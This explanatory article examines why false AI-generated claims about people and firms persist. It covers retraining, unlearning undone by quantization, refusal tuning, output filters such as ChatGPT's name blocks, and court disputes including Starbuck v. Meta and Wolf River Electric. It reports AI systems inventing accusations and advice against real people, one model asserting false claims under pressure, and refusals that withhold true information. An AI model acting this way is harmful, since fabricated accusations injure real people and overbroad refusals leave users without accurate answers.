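Continued training starts from the existing weights and adds newer text. Google doesn't publish its recipe for the Flash models, but its description fits this approach. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) states that the model builds on Gemini 3.7 Flash and has a cutoff of March 2026, but that its knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025. Continued training is a weaker remedy for a single false claim, because the claim is still in the weights when training begins and nothing targets it. New pages about Tarn Hill could outweigh the claim, but if the new text never mentions the firm, the claim will probably remain.

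Later tuning, or post-training, uses a much smaller set of examples and ratings to shape how the model answers. It can be quick, as when Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026 and, two weeks later, a cybersecurity version that Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe as a post-training version of the same model. Tuning could make a model more cautious about accusations in general, but the examples would not normally include anything about Tarn Hill.

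A developer can supply a single fact faster by writing it into the instructions the model receives before every conversation. The software developer Simon Willison documented that Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 5 with a dispute over export controls that arose after the model's training data ended. This works for one important event but would not work for thousands of small firms, because the model would have to process every correction before answering anything.

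Newer versions aren't always more truthful. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert false claims.

### How old is the training data?

The table compares cutoffs with release dates. The gap runs from the end of the cutoff month, rounded to the nearest month.

| Developer | Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap in months |
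|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 13 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | 19 May 2026 | 16 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (January 2025 in some domains) | 2 September 2026 | 5 (19) |

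The dates for Anthropic's models come from the company's pages *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, and Astra's cutoff comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, the table uses Google's cutoff for the whole Gemini 3 family. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to Gemini 3 Pro for training data details, and Google's summary for the EU (2026) gives January 2025 as that model's cutoff.

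Releases now come weeks apart. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But a developer can improve a model's coding or reasoning without repeating the expensive work of collecting fresh text and training on trillions of tokens. Google released Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash within 43 days, all with a March 2026 knowledge cutoff, according to *AI Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a guide from Temso, which tracks brands in AI answers. Three Claude models share a January 2026 cutoff, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* Temso found no published cutoff for Gemini 4 Argon or Carbon.

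If the blogger published the false post in February 2026 and corrected it on 22 March, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Fable 5 came out after the correction, but their training data is too old to include either version. Fable 5.1, released 163 days after the correction, is the only Claude model in the table whose training data could include the corrected post, but that data could also include the original false post. Upgrading from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could therefore put the lawsuit claim into the weights for the first time.

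### Why retraining can bring the claim back

A new training set usually contains a lot of old text. OpenAI collected the crawled pages for Astra between about March 2013 and May 2026. If a crawler copied the blogger's post in February, the March correction adds a second version to the collection and doesn't necessarily remove the first.

Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes a test of this problem by Cheng, Marone and colleagues. They measured how well language models predicted the text of dated versions of the same documents. A model finds text similar to its training data easier to predict, so its predictions should get worse on versions newer than what it learned. For many subjects, predictions got worse on versions dated well before the model's stated cutoff. Recent crawls contained outdated pages, and the software that removes near-duplicates could obscure which version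 of a document remained.

The researchers could trace these causes in Olmo because its developer, the research institute Ai2, makes its training data public. Tarn Hill's owner can't do the same for a commercial model. *Claude Opus 5*, a review by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that Anthropic's training summary gives little detail on how the company keeps up with people's requests to exercise their data rights.

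Developers also train new models on text written by older ones. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of Astra's training text. A false claim could pass from an old model to a new one this way. This seems unlikely for a claim about a local solar installer, because OpenAI describes most of this text as practice material for skills such as coding and reasoning.

The mix-up with Tarn Hill Home Finance is more likely to cause trouble. The newspaper's report on the lender is accurate, so there is no reason to exclude it from future training sets, and each new model could confuse the two firms again. The owner's denial page could help if a training crawler collects it before the next cutoff.

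### Old versions that stay in use

Anthropic says it will keep Claude Fable 5 running until at least 9 June 2027, although it now lists the model as legacy. Amazon plans to host GPT-6 Astra until at least 8 September 2027, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. Other companies build products on these models, and OpenAI lets them lock in one version to keep its behavior consistent, which also preserves its mistakes.

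OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but Temso reports that other companies' software was still using it in November, 37 months after its knowledge cutoff. The lawsuit claim could disappear from ChatGPT while a home-improvement website's chatbot, built on an older model, kept repeating a version of it.

Google sometimes retires models much faster. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash 56 days later, according to its developer changelog. Developers could then no longer use the old version through Google's developer interface. But Google built 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash, so a false claim in the old model's weights could easily have passed to the new one.

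False claims are hardest to remove from models that people have downloaded. Google released Gemma 4 for anyone to download in April 2026, and the hosting company Melious gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. Google can publish a corrected Gemma and ask people to switch, but it can't recall the copies on their computers. The activist Robby Starbuck has alleged in court that Bard, Gemini and Gemma all made false claims about him, and Google has contested the allegations.

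### Can a model unlearn one claim?

Machine unlearning trains a model to lose specified content while keeping its other abilities. The developer collects a forget set, such as sentences about the state suing Tarn Hill Solar, and a retain set of text that the model should still handle well. A simple version adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −F + λR

F is the model's prediction error on the forget set and R is its error on the retain set. Because of the minus sign, training increases F, so the lawsuit sentences become less likely. A larger λ protects everything else more.

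*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that somebody has to identify the unwanted content first. That is easy if the model learned the claim from the blogger's post. If the model is only guessing, the developer could use its false answers as the forget set, but whatever causes the guess might remain.

Removing the whole claim and nothing else is also hard. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures that existing tests often miss. In under-forgetting, the content resurfaces when someone asks about it indirectly, as it can after a direct edit. In over-forgetting, the model also loses unrelated knowledge, which here could include the real lawsuit against the lender.

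Unlearned content can return when the developer compresses the model. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight less precisely to save memory and computing. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) describes four-bit compression, which cuts memory use fourfold, as the standard last step before release. *QUAIL* (2026), which concerns the unlearning of misinformation, explains why this can undo the work. Compression rounds each weight to the nearest of a few values, separated by a step of:

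Δ = (highest weight − lowest weight) / 2ᴺ

If the weights run from −1 to 1 and N, the number of bits, is 4, the step is 0.125. The nearest permitted values to 0.30 are then 0.25 and 0.375, so a weight of 0.30 rounds to 0.25. If unlearning has moved that weight to 0.31, it still rounds to 0.25, which erases the change. When this happens to enough weights, the compressed model behaves as if nobody had tried to remove the claim. With eight-bit compression, the step in this example is about 0.008, so the same change would survive.

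In *Forgetting That Sticks*, the removed content came back after four-bit compression with every gradient-based method tested. Zhang and colleagues had already reported the problem in 2025, and *KUDA* (2026) used their procedure to test a new method. With that method, the removed content did not consistently return at eight or four bits, although the four-bit models became somewhat less useful.

Other researchers try to change fewer weights by larger amounts. If a method puts the same total change (the square root of the summed squares) into 1% of the weights, each of those weights changes ten times as much and is more likely to cross a rounding boundary. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights improves resistance to compression. On a news test with LLaMA2-7B, this approach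 widened the gap between retained and forgotten knowledge by up to 8.0% compared with an earlier method. It reduced the return of forgotten content but did not prevent it.

Further tuning can also bring back removed content, even when the new text seems harmless. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites Hu and colleagues (2025), who revived forgotten passages from a novel by tuning a model on text about the novel's characters. In an earlier test by Deeb and Roger, a model that had unlearned business questions recovered them after training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that a shared topic explains only part of the effect and attributes much of the rest to similar sentence structure. If the same holds for claims about companies, accurate sentences about attorneys general suing other firms could revive the false claim about Tarn Hill.

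A developer therefore has to test the tuned and compressed model it will release, then test again whenever it builds another version from that model.

### Tuning a model to hold back about people

Developers can also tune a model to guess less often about people and firms that rarely appear in its training data. One method is to ask the model the same factual questions many times and check its answers. If the answers are usually wrong or keep changing, the developer trains the model to decline to answer or to search the web first. This could prevent false claims about thousands of small firms, including those whose owners never complain.

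Figures that OpenAI published in September 2025 suggest how large the effect could be. They compare two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |

The second model gave about a third as many wrong answers, while its share of right answers fell by only two percentage points. When it answered, it was still wrong more than half the time. The models differ in other ways, so a greater willingness to decline may not explain all of the improvement. SimpleQA also doesn't test questions about private people, about whom models have even less information.

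If a developer's training process gives one point for a right answer and deducts nothing for a wrong one, guessing is always worthwhile for the model. OpenAI's researchers proposed deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence they want the model to have before it answers. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A developer could set t higher for accusations than for harmless details such as the city of a firm's head office.

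The drawback is more refusals, some of them unhelpful. A homeowner considering a loan from Tarn Hill Home Finance ought to hear about the real lawsuit, but wouldn't from a model that declined every question about a small company's legal troubles. In the Ahrefs experiment with an invented paperweight maker, Claude avoided the planted stories by answering that the firm did not exist, which would be another false claim if the firm were real. Google DeepMind reports that the rate of unjustified refusals was 1.1 percentage points higher in Gemini 3.8 Flash than in its predecessor, though still low overall.

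This kind of tuning works best when the model is guessing. If many copies of the blogger's post went into the training data, the model may give the same false answer every time, and a check that looks for inconsistent answers would miss it. A model trained to search first may find the corrected post, but it could just as easily find an uncorrected copy.

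## How well does blocking the answer work?

Tarn Hill Solar is losing customers now, and a better model may be months away. In the meantime, the operator could use suppression, which blocks an answer before it reaches the reader without changing what produced it. Suppression works whether the lawsuit claim came from the blogger's post, a mix-up with the lender or the model's weights. It also works on cached answers, as long as they pass through the same block.

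Operators don't publish how long a block takes to set up, so the times in this table are rough estimates.

| Method | Likely time to set up | What it misses | What it wrongly hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse any answer that contains a name | Hours | Other spellings, descriptions of the person, other products | Everything true about that person and anyone with the same name |
| Show no AI summary for certain searches | Hours to days | Reworded searches, chatbots | Accurate summaries for the same searches |
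| Check each draft against a list of false claims | Weeks to build, then about a day per claim | Hints, and advice based on the claim | Some denials, and true claims about similar names |
| Give the model a verified correction | Weeks to build, then about a day per claim | Questions that don't trigger the correction | A true accusation, if the correction is wrong |

### Refusing to write a name

Around the start of December 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it could not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that the chatbot would begin to answer, then delete what it had written and display "I'm unable to produce a response." According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, typing the name anywhere in a message ended the chat, and so did asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left.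 The second result suggests that the filter checked the model's replies as well as the user's messages.

The filter was also very literal. IFLScience's *ChatGPT won't say the name David Mayer* reports that ChatGPT repeated "David Meyer" without trouble.

Users soon found other names that caused the same error, and several belonged to people who had complained. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT named him among those found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). The law professor Jonathan Turley had written about a sexual harassment claim that ChatGPT invented and attributed to a *Washington Post* article that didn't exist. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained publicly how to demand that OpenAI delete personal data.

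The link to complaints is plausible but doesn't explain every name. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* found no reason for the block on television anchor David Faber's name. Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain's name was also blocked, and he said he had never asked for it.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and later that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake. According to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, OpenAI fixed that name within days but would not discuss individual cases. The other names still caused errors.

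These blocks lasted a long time. A Techdirt reader noticed the block on Hood's name about a month after his legal threat, so ChatGPT had probably been refusing to write it for about a year and a half. In April 2025, the campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked ChatGPT about Turley and still got a refusal. It's unclear whether any of the names remain blocked.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the filter was meant to protect, if any. One candidate was a theater historian in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the historian's name as an alias, which disrupted his travel and bank transfers for years. The filter also failed to distinguish between people with the same name, because it matched only a string of letters, so it would have ended the chat of any other David Mayer who pasted in a résumé for editing.

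After the fix, ChatGPT replied that the name could refer to several people and asked for more detail, according to Entrepreneur. When people share a name, that is a better response than an error message.

Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, objects that OpenAI erased people from ChatGPT's answers instead of correcting the error. He says the company never contacted him. The block also covered only ChatGPT, so it could not have stopped Microsoft's Bing, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 and had also repeated the harassment claim.

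A filter on "Tarn Hill Solar" would hide the firm's address and services along with the lawsuit claim. A filter on "Tarn Hill" would also hide the real lawsuit against Tarn Hill Home Finance.

### Robby Starbuck's dispute with Meta

The activist Robby Starbuck gives the most detailed public account of a failed name block. His complaint in *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025) alleges that Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says he was at home in Tennessee that day and has never been arrested.

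He learned of the claim when someone posted a screenshot of it on X. The table gives his version of what followed.

| Date | Days since first notice | What Starbuck alleges |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2024 | 0 | He tagged Meta executives on X, and his lawyer sent Meta a letter with screenshots |
| 8 August | 3 | Meta's lawyer said an investigation was under way, while Meta AI repeated the claim to at least three people |
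| 12 August | 7 | His lawyer sent new screenshots, in which Meta AI said he had been charged with a misdemeanor |
| 23 August | 18 | Meta's lawyer said that Meta had made "enhancements" and considered the matter closed |
| 4 December | 121 | Meta AI had repeated the claim to a relative and a colleague |
| 11 April 2025 | 249 | Meta AI's website declined to answer questions about him |
| 21 April | 259 | Meta AI's voice feature told a colleague that he had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor |
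| 29 April | 267 | He sued Meta in Delaware |

On 9 August, his lawyer also received a reply from a Meta support address suggesting that he contact whoever had posted the content. Meta's own chatbot had written the statement, so there was no outside poster to contact, as there would be for a Facebook post.

The alleged block failed in April 2025, when Starbuck asked Meta AI who had changed diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. He didn't give his own name, but Meta AI named him, and its next answer mentioned "involvement in the January 6th Capitol riot." If the block was already in place, it must have checked users' questions but not the chatbot's answers.

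The other failure was in the voice feature, which, in Starbuck's recordings, repeated the riot claim, added that he had promoted Holocaust denial, and suggested that the authorities consider removing his parental rights. He played what he said was the voice feature in his video announcing the lawsuit, according to Deseret News' *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (2025). The simplest explanation is that the block covered only written chats, but the complaint can't establish this because Starbuck could see only the answers.

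He also objected to the block, arguing in his complaint that when a chatbot refuses to discuss someone, users wonder what that person did wrong.

Meta's lawyer told Robby Starbuck in August 2024 that the company's disclaimer covered inaccurate answers and that other AI tools gave similar ones. Starbuck said he knew of no other tool that had made these accusations before Meta AI did. After he sued, Meta said it had "already released updates and will continue to do so," according to Value the Markets' *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck sues Meta over AI responses about him*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, then apologized to him on X and acknowledged that the earlier fix had not addressed the underlying problem.

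Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025. Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on preventing bias in its AI, according to Duffy's CNN report, *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. Eulerpool's *Meta agrees with Robby Starbuck on collaboration for politically neutral AI* (2025) reports that neither side disclosed the financial terms. The case never went to trial, so no court tested Starbuck's account. His screenshots also can't show how often Meta AI made the claim, because he doesn't report how many answers omitted it.

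### Hiding the summary for certain searches

A search engine can withhold its AI summary and still show the ordinary results. This does much less damage than a name filter, because the homeowner can still find Tarn Hill's website. It also attracts less suspicion, because a missing summary looks normal. Google showed none for most of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran.

In January 2026, Google removed AI Overviews for at least two searches about liver tests. *The Guardian* had found that the summaries gave normal ranges without explaining that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity. One of the searches was "what is the normal range for liver blood tests," according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026).

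At first, people could get around the removal by rewording the search. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust pointed out that "lft reference range" still brought up a summary. Particle's *Google Removes AI Overviews for Select Health Searches After Safety Probe*, an automated news digest, says later checks found that such variants had stopped showing summaries too. If so, Google closed each gap only after someone found it.

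Google seems to prefer broader rules. In *AI Overviews*, its 2024 post about errors such as the advice to eat rocks, Google wrote that it works on updates that help with many queries at once, rather than just fixing queries one by one. In the liver case, it told *The Guardian* that it does not comment on individual removals, according to Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*.

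Google could hide overviews for every search that includes the full name "Tarn Hill Solar", such as "is Tarn Hill Solar in trouble?" or "can I trust Tarn Hill Solar?" This wouldn't cover a search like "which local solar installers are being sued?", because it doesn't name the firm. It also wouldn't cover questions about the firm put to a chatbot, which has no ordinary results to show instead.

### Checking each draft for the claim

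A more precise filter would check each draft against a list of known false claims before the homeowner sees it. If the draft repeated the lawsuit claim, the engine would delete the sentence or write a new answer. Everything else about Tarn Hill would stay available.

Google says in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* that its systems automatically prevent content that violates its policies from appearing. The document doesn't describe a list of false claims about named people or firms, and there is little public evidence that any operator keeps one.

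A filter that blocks false answers has to judge meaning, because the same accusation can be worded in many ways. A German court recently held Google responsible for overviews that linked publishers to scams. The publishers had sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not promptly stop similar claims, according to Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026). A list that matched only the exact sentences in a complaint would also let similar claims through.

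Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers about Tarn Hill repeat the lawsuit claim. The filter catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the other answers, such as "there is no lawsuit against Tarn Hill Solar." It stops 45 false answers, lets 5 through and blocks about 10 good ones, which is probably worth it.

Then the blogger corrects the post, and the claim falls to 1 in 1,000 answers. The filter still blocks about 10 good answers per 1,000 but stops at most one false answer. More than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes, so the operator should review each entry on the list and remove it once it does more harm than good.

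Advice based on a false claim is harder to catch than the claim itself. Starbuck alleges that Meta AI's voice feature told him, "Avoid hiring Robby Starbuck." That sentence doesn't mention the riot, so a filter for the riot claim would miss it, even if the false claim was the reason for the advice.

A filter can also act too late, because many chatbots display an answer as they write it. ChatGPT deleted its replies about David Mayer only after users had seen part of them. To keep the lawsuit claim off the screen, the engine would have to hold back each sentence until the filter had checked it, which would make answers slower.

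### Giving the model the correct facts

The operator could also add a short note to the model's instructions whenever Tarn Hill comes up: "Tarn Hill Solar is not being sued by the attorney general. The lawsuit is against Tarn Hill Home Finance, a separate company." Unlike a filter, the note lets the engine answer questions about the lawsuit correctly and keep the true claim about the lender.

This resembles SCR, which adds only the relevant corrections to the model's input. In tests by Ren and colleagues, SCR worked better than changing the model's weights directly.

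The Starbuck complaint includes examples of what a corrected answer might look like. When users asked ChatGPT about him, it replied that no credible evidence placed him at the Capitol and identified Meta AI as the source of the claim. Grok gave a similar answer. Both had searched public sources, which by then covered the dispute. Tarn Hill has no such coverage, so its note would have to come from the operator.

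The note has to appear at the right time. If the engine checks only the question for names, it will miss a request for "solar firms with legal problems," just as Meta's alleged block missed Starbuck when he described himself without using his name. The engine should also check the draft for names and, if it finds one, rewrite the answer with the note. The note should also include an instruction not to mention the lawsuit unprompted. Otherwise, customers who ask about prices could read a denial of a rumor they had never heard.

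The greater danger is a false note, perhaps one requested by a firm that really had been sued. The engine would then confidently repeat a false denial. OpenAI already accepts requests to stop inaccurate personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. But it says in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* that it judges accuracy from the information it receives and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts." A note can also go out of date. If the state sued Tarn Hill Solar next year, the operator would have to remove the note.

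### When a block is worth the cost

The best argument for suppression is that the operator can act before it knows what went wrong, or even who is right. In the earlier example, Tarn Hill's correction took 25 days, including seven for assessing the complaint. If Google hid overviews about the firm on the first day, searchers would avoid most of their exposure to the false claim during that period, and the firm would lose only a summary.

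But the recorded blocks do not show that companies act this fast. About a month after Hood's threat, ChatGPT was failing on his name. By Starbuck's account, Meta AI was still answering questions about him 121 days after his first notice, and the first refusals he documents came on day 249. A filter may take an hour to write, but someone with the authority to act on the complaint has to read it first.

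Techdirt argues that hard-coded name blocks don't scale and mainly protect companies from the loudest complainants. That seems right for name filters, since blocking thousands of common names would make a chatbot useless. The objection is weaker for hiding summaries or adding notes, which leave most information available. In a Fortune article about the Starbuck case, law professor James Grimmelmann called preventing such false statements "an honestly difficult problem," so a partial measure may sometimes be the best one available.

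A quick block could also help a dishonest firm. If every complaint hid an accusation for a week, a company facing a real lawsuit could complain just before a sales campaign to keep the accusation out of AI answers while the campaign ran. For an unverified complaint, hiding the AI summary is safer than adding a denial, because the news reports would still appear in the ordinary search results.

Any block also makes the underlying fault harder for outsiders to see. Tarn Hill's owner could get 3,000 refusals without learning whether the model would still make the claim. The operator can find out by testing the engine with the block switched off, and should do so before lifting the block or launching a product that the block doesn't cover, such as a voice feature.

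## How long did false claims last in the public disputes?

Tarn Hill Solar is fictional, but several real people and companies have taken Google to court over false answers, and the dates in their cases help show how long the false claims lasted. In the table, "alleged" marks a detail from the complainant's court papers, "found" marks one that a judge stated in a ruling, and "reported" marks one from the press.

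| Dispute | First seen | First notice | Google's response | Last recorded appearance | Days from notice to last appearance | Latest recorded step in the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf River Electric | About 2 September 2024 (alleged) | 14 March 2025 (found) | Said it "acted quickly to fix it" (reported) | 11 November 2025 (reported) | 242 | Federal judge returned it to Minnesota state court, January 2026 |
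| Two Munich publishers | 20 January 2026 (found) | 2 February 2026 (found) | Sent the lawyers to a web form that day and asked for more information on 24 February (reported) | 10 February 2026 (found) | 8 | Injunction on 28 May 2026, which Google said it would appeal |
| James Keene, life-sentence claim | 24–30 May 2025 (alleged) | 27 May 2025 (alleged) | Apologized privately (alleged) | 15 June 2026 (alleged) | 384 | Amended complaint, 14 October 2026 |
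| Robby Starbuck, 2023 claims | December 2023 (alleged) | 13 December 2023 (alleged) | An employee contacted him that day (alleged) | No clear date | Unknown | Part of the case below |
| Robby Starbuck, 2025 claims | 14 August 2025 (alleged) | 31 July 2025, contents unknown (alleged) | None (alleged) | 17 October 2025 (alleged) | 78 | Judge refused to dismiss it, 24 July 2026 |

In Starbuck's separate dispute with Meta, the equivalent gap was 259 days by his account. These figures don't measure correction delays, because nobody outside the companies knows when each claim stopped appearing. They also depend on how long each complainant kept searching, so they are weak evidence of how hard a claim was to fix.

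### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, had almost exactly the same problem as Tarn Hill. An AI Overview stated that Wolf River "is currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The company says the attorney general has never sued it. Its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), filed under the firm's legal name, alleges that employees discovered the false claim around 2 September 2024.

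The September date is based on the employees' account. The wording quoted in the complaint matches a screenshot in Wolf River Electric's court papers from 5 March 2025. The AI overview in the screenshot cited a newspaper article dated 8 November 2024, so the employees must have seen an earlier version in September.

The earliest notice to Google on record is the lawsuit itself. The complaint mentions no earlier message, though someone at Wolf River may have reported the overview through Google's feedback button. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes a federal judge's finding that Wolf River served the complaint on 14 March 2025, along with a letter claiming $24.7 million in damages for 2024. PPC Land gives the date of service as 12 March. The judge's date is 193 days after the false claim was discovered.

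All the lost sales that the complaint itemizes came before that notice. Between 3 and 11 March 2025, two customers and a nonprofit canceled contracts worth about $364,000 in total, and another customer turned down a $26,400 proposal. Google could not have prevented those losses even by removing the claim within an hour of receiving the complaint. One of Google's defenses is that Wolf River failed to limit its own losses, and six months without a documented complaint could support that argument.

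Google filed its formal answer on 22 April, 39 days after the notice. It denied an allegation that the overview "remains online and continues to harm Wolf River." Google may have been denying only the harm, so we can't tell from its answer whether the false claim had disappeared by then. In an amended complaint on 23 May, the plaintiffs repeated that the false answers were still online. They also added allegations about overviews that described four of the company's executives as defendants in lawsuits that didn't exist. A fix that covered only searches for the company's name could have missed these overviews.

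Google later acknowledged that "with any new technology, mistakes can happen," and said it had acted quickly once it learned of the problem. PPC Land, which quotes the statement, gives no date for the fix. It reports that on 11 November 2025, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced an answer stating that the company was "facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota attorney general." That was 242 days after the notice and 435 days after the employees' discovery.

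Google may have quickly fixed the answers to the searches that Wolf River had reported but left the claim in answers to other wordings. The searches documented in the original complaint all contain the word "lawsuit" or "sued," and the November search contained neither. The overviews about liver tests similarly came back at first when people reworded the search. But the claim may also have kept appearing in a small share of answers the whole time, and a single search in November isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

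The evidence points to a synthesis error, although no court has ruled on that. According to the complaint, none of the cited pages stated that the attorney general had sued Wolf River. Two of them, an official press release and a local radio station's report, didn't mention the company at all.

Some of the sources the overviews cited were customer reviews of Wolf River, so PPC Land can't be right that none of them mentioned the company. The overviews also cited a *Star Tribune* article about the attorney general's lawsuit against four solar lenders. The article's search snippet describes a homeowner who contacted Wolf River because the company advertised heavily on the radio. Wolf River's name and a real lawsuit therefore appeared in the same article, which could easily have led to the mix-up.

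The details of the false claim also varied with the search. One overview dated the lawsuit to April 2022 and another to March 2024, when the attorney general sued other solar companies and lenders. Another overview called Wolf River a lender, though it doesn't make loans. If every cited page was accurate, those pages contained no error for the company to get corrected.

By March 2025, the accusation may have had a source outside Google. The complaint says that a Reddit user repeated it on 27 February and suggests that people like this user were relying on Google. A results page that the company saved on 5 March lists a Reddit thread with the accusation in its snippet. Google could now retrieve its own mistake from Reddit, so fixing the summary might not have been enough.

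When someone typed the company's name, Google's search box also suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement." Google says these suggestions reflect real searches by other people, so people who looked up the supposed lawsuit may have helped produce suggestions that led others to the false overview. The suggestions come from a different system, so removing the overview would not necessarily have removed them.

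### The Munich publishers

The Munich case has the best record of notice because a court examined it. According to PPC Land, someone searched for a publisher's name and *Betrugsmasche* (German for "fraud scheme") on 20 January 2026. The overview said the publisher was known for disreputable business practices and included a section on what readers could do about it. A search on 26 January produced a similar answer.

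The publisher and a subsidiary had their lawyers send Google a formal warning on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to a web form, where they submitted the complaint again. On 10 February, another search produced substantially the same accusations. Google asked for more information on 24 February, 22 days after the warning.

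Eight days from notice to the last recorded appearance isn't long, given that the operator's staff in the Tarn Hill example took seven days just to assess the complaint. The request on 24 February is more worrying, because Google had apparently not finished assessing the complaint after three weeks. If so, the complaint stalled before anyone chose a technical remedy, and a faster index or a better model would not have helped. This is only an inference, and it depends on what the lawyers submitted. If they left out the search terms or the screenshots, Google had good reason to ask for more.

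The false claim was probably common for that search, since all three documented searches produced it. If the searches were independent and the publishers didn't leave out any that lacked the claim, a rate below about 37% would produce three false answers in three searches less than 5% of the time. The evidence is much weaker for Wolf River in November, where the record contains one false answer and no count of searches.

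The court found that some of the claims, including connections between the publishers and other named companies, were synthesis errors because they appeared in none of the cited pages. Other accusations, such as luring customers into subscription traps, may have come partly from those pages. Google argued that it was only bringing together information from third parties. A single answer may therefore have contained both kinds of error, and correcting the web pages would then have removed only some of the accusations.

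On 28 May, 115 days after the first letter, the court issued a preliminary injunction that bans Google from repeating specific claims. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The last documented search was in February, so the injunction isn't evidence that the claims were still appearing in May. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal.

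### James Keene

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, says he complained within days of the first false answer. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, describes his latest legal complaint, which contains allegations that no court has yet tested.

Keene alleges that between 24 and 30 May 2025, Google, citing Wikipedia, stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole, and later added that the sentence was for murdering three women. He says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. He complained on 27 and 31 May, and again after another disputed answer on 27 June. He alleges that Google privately apologized and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

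On 15 June 2026, according to the complaint, an overview again stated that Keene was serving life without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina. This counts as a recurrence because the essential claim was the same despite the new location. The recurrence came 384 days after his first complaint.

The other statements from 2026 are different claims. Overviews allegedly called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" on 8 July and a former drug kingpin on 27 September, and described a ten-year sentence for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons on 28 September. Keene denies that he ever sold guns, faced weapons charges or was a kingpin. The correction delay for these claims would start when he reported them to Google. Bot Mutiny's account gives no date for such a report, which could have come as late as the amended complaint.

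The complaint accuses Google of failing to act for 17 months, a figure that treats all these statements as one problem. The documented appearances of the life-sentence claim span just under 13 months. The claim may not have appeared continuously during that time, because the account lists no false answers between 27 June 2025 and 15 June 2026. Google may have fixed it in the summer of 2025, and a change of model or sources may then have brought it back. The claim could also have kept appearing occasionally without anyone taking a screenshot.

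This also looks like a synthesis error. *Black Bird* tells how Keene, then in prison himself, befriended a suspected serial killer for the FBI. Accurate articles about Keene also discuss another prisoner and much worse crimes, and a model could easily attach those details to Keene. If so, the same articles could cause the mix-up again even after the reported answers were fixed. A verified note identifying the two men would be a better remedy, as long as it also covered questions such as the one about Keene's net worth, which allegedly led to an answer calling him a criminal.

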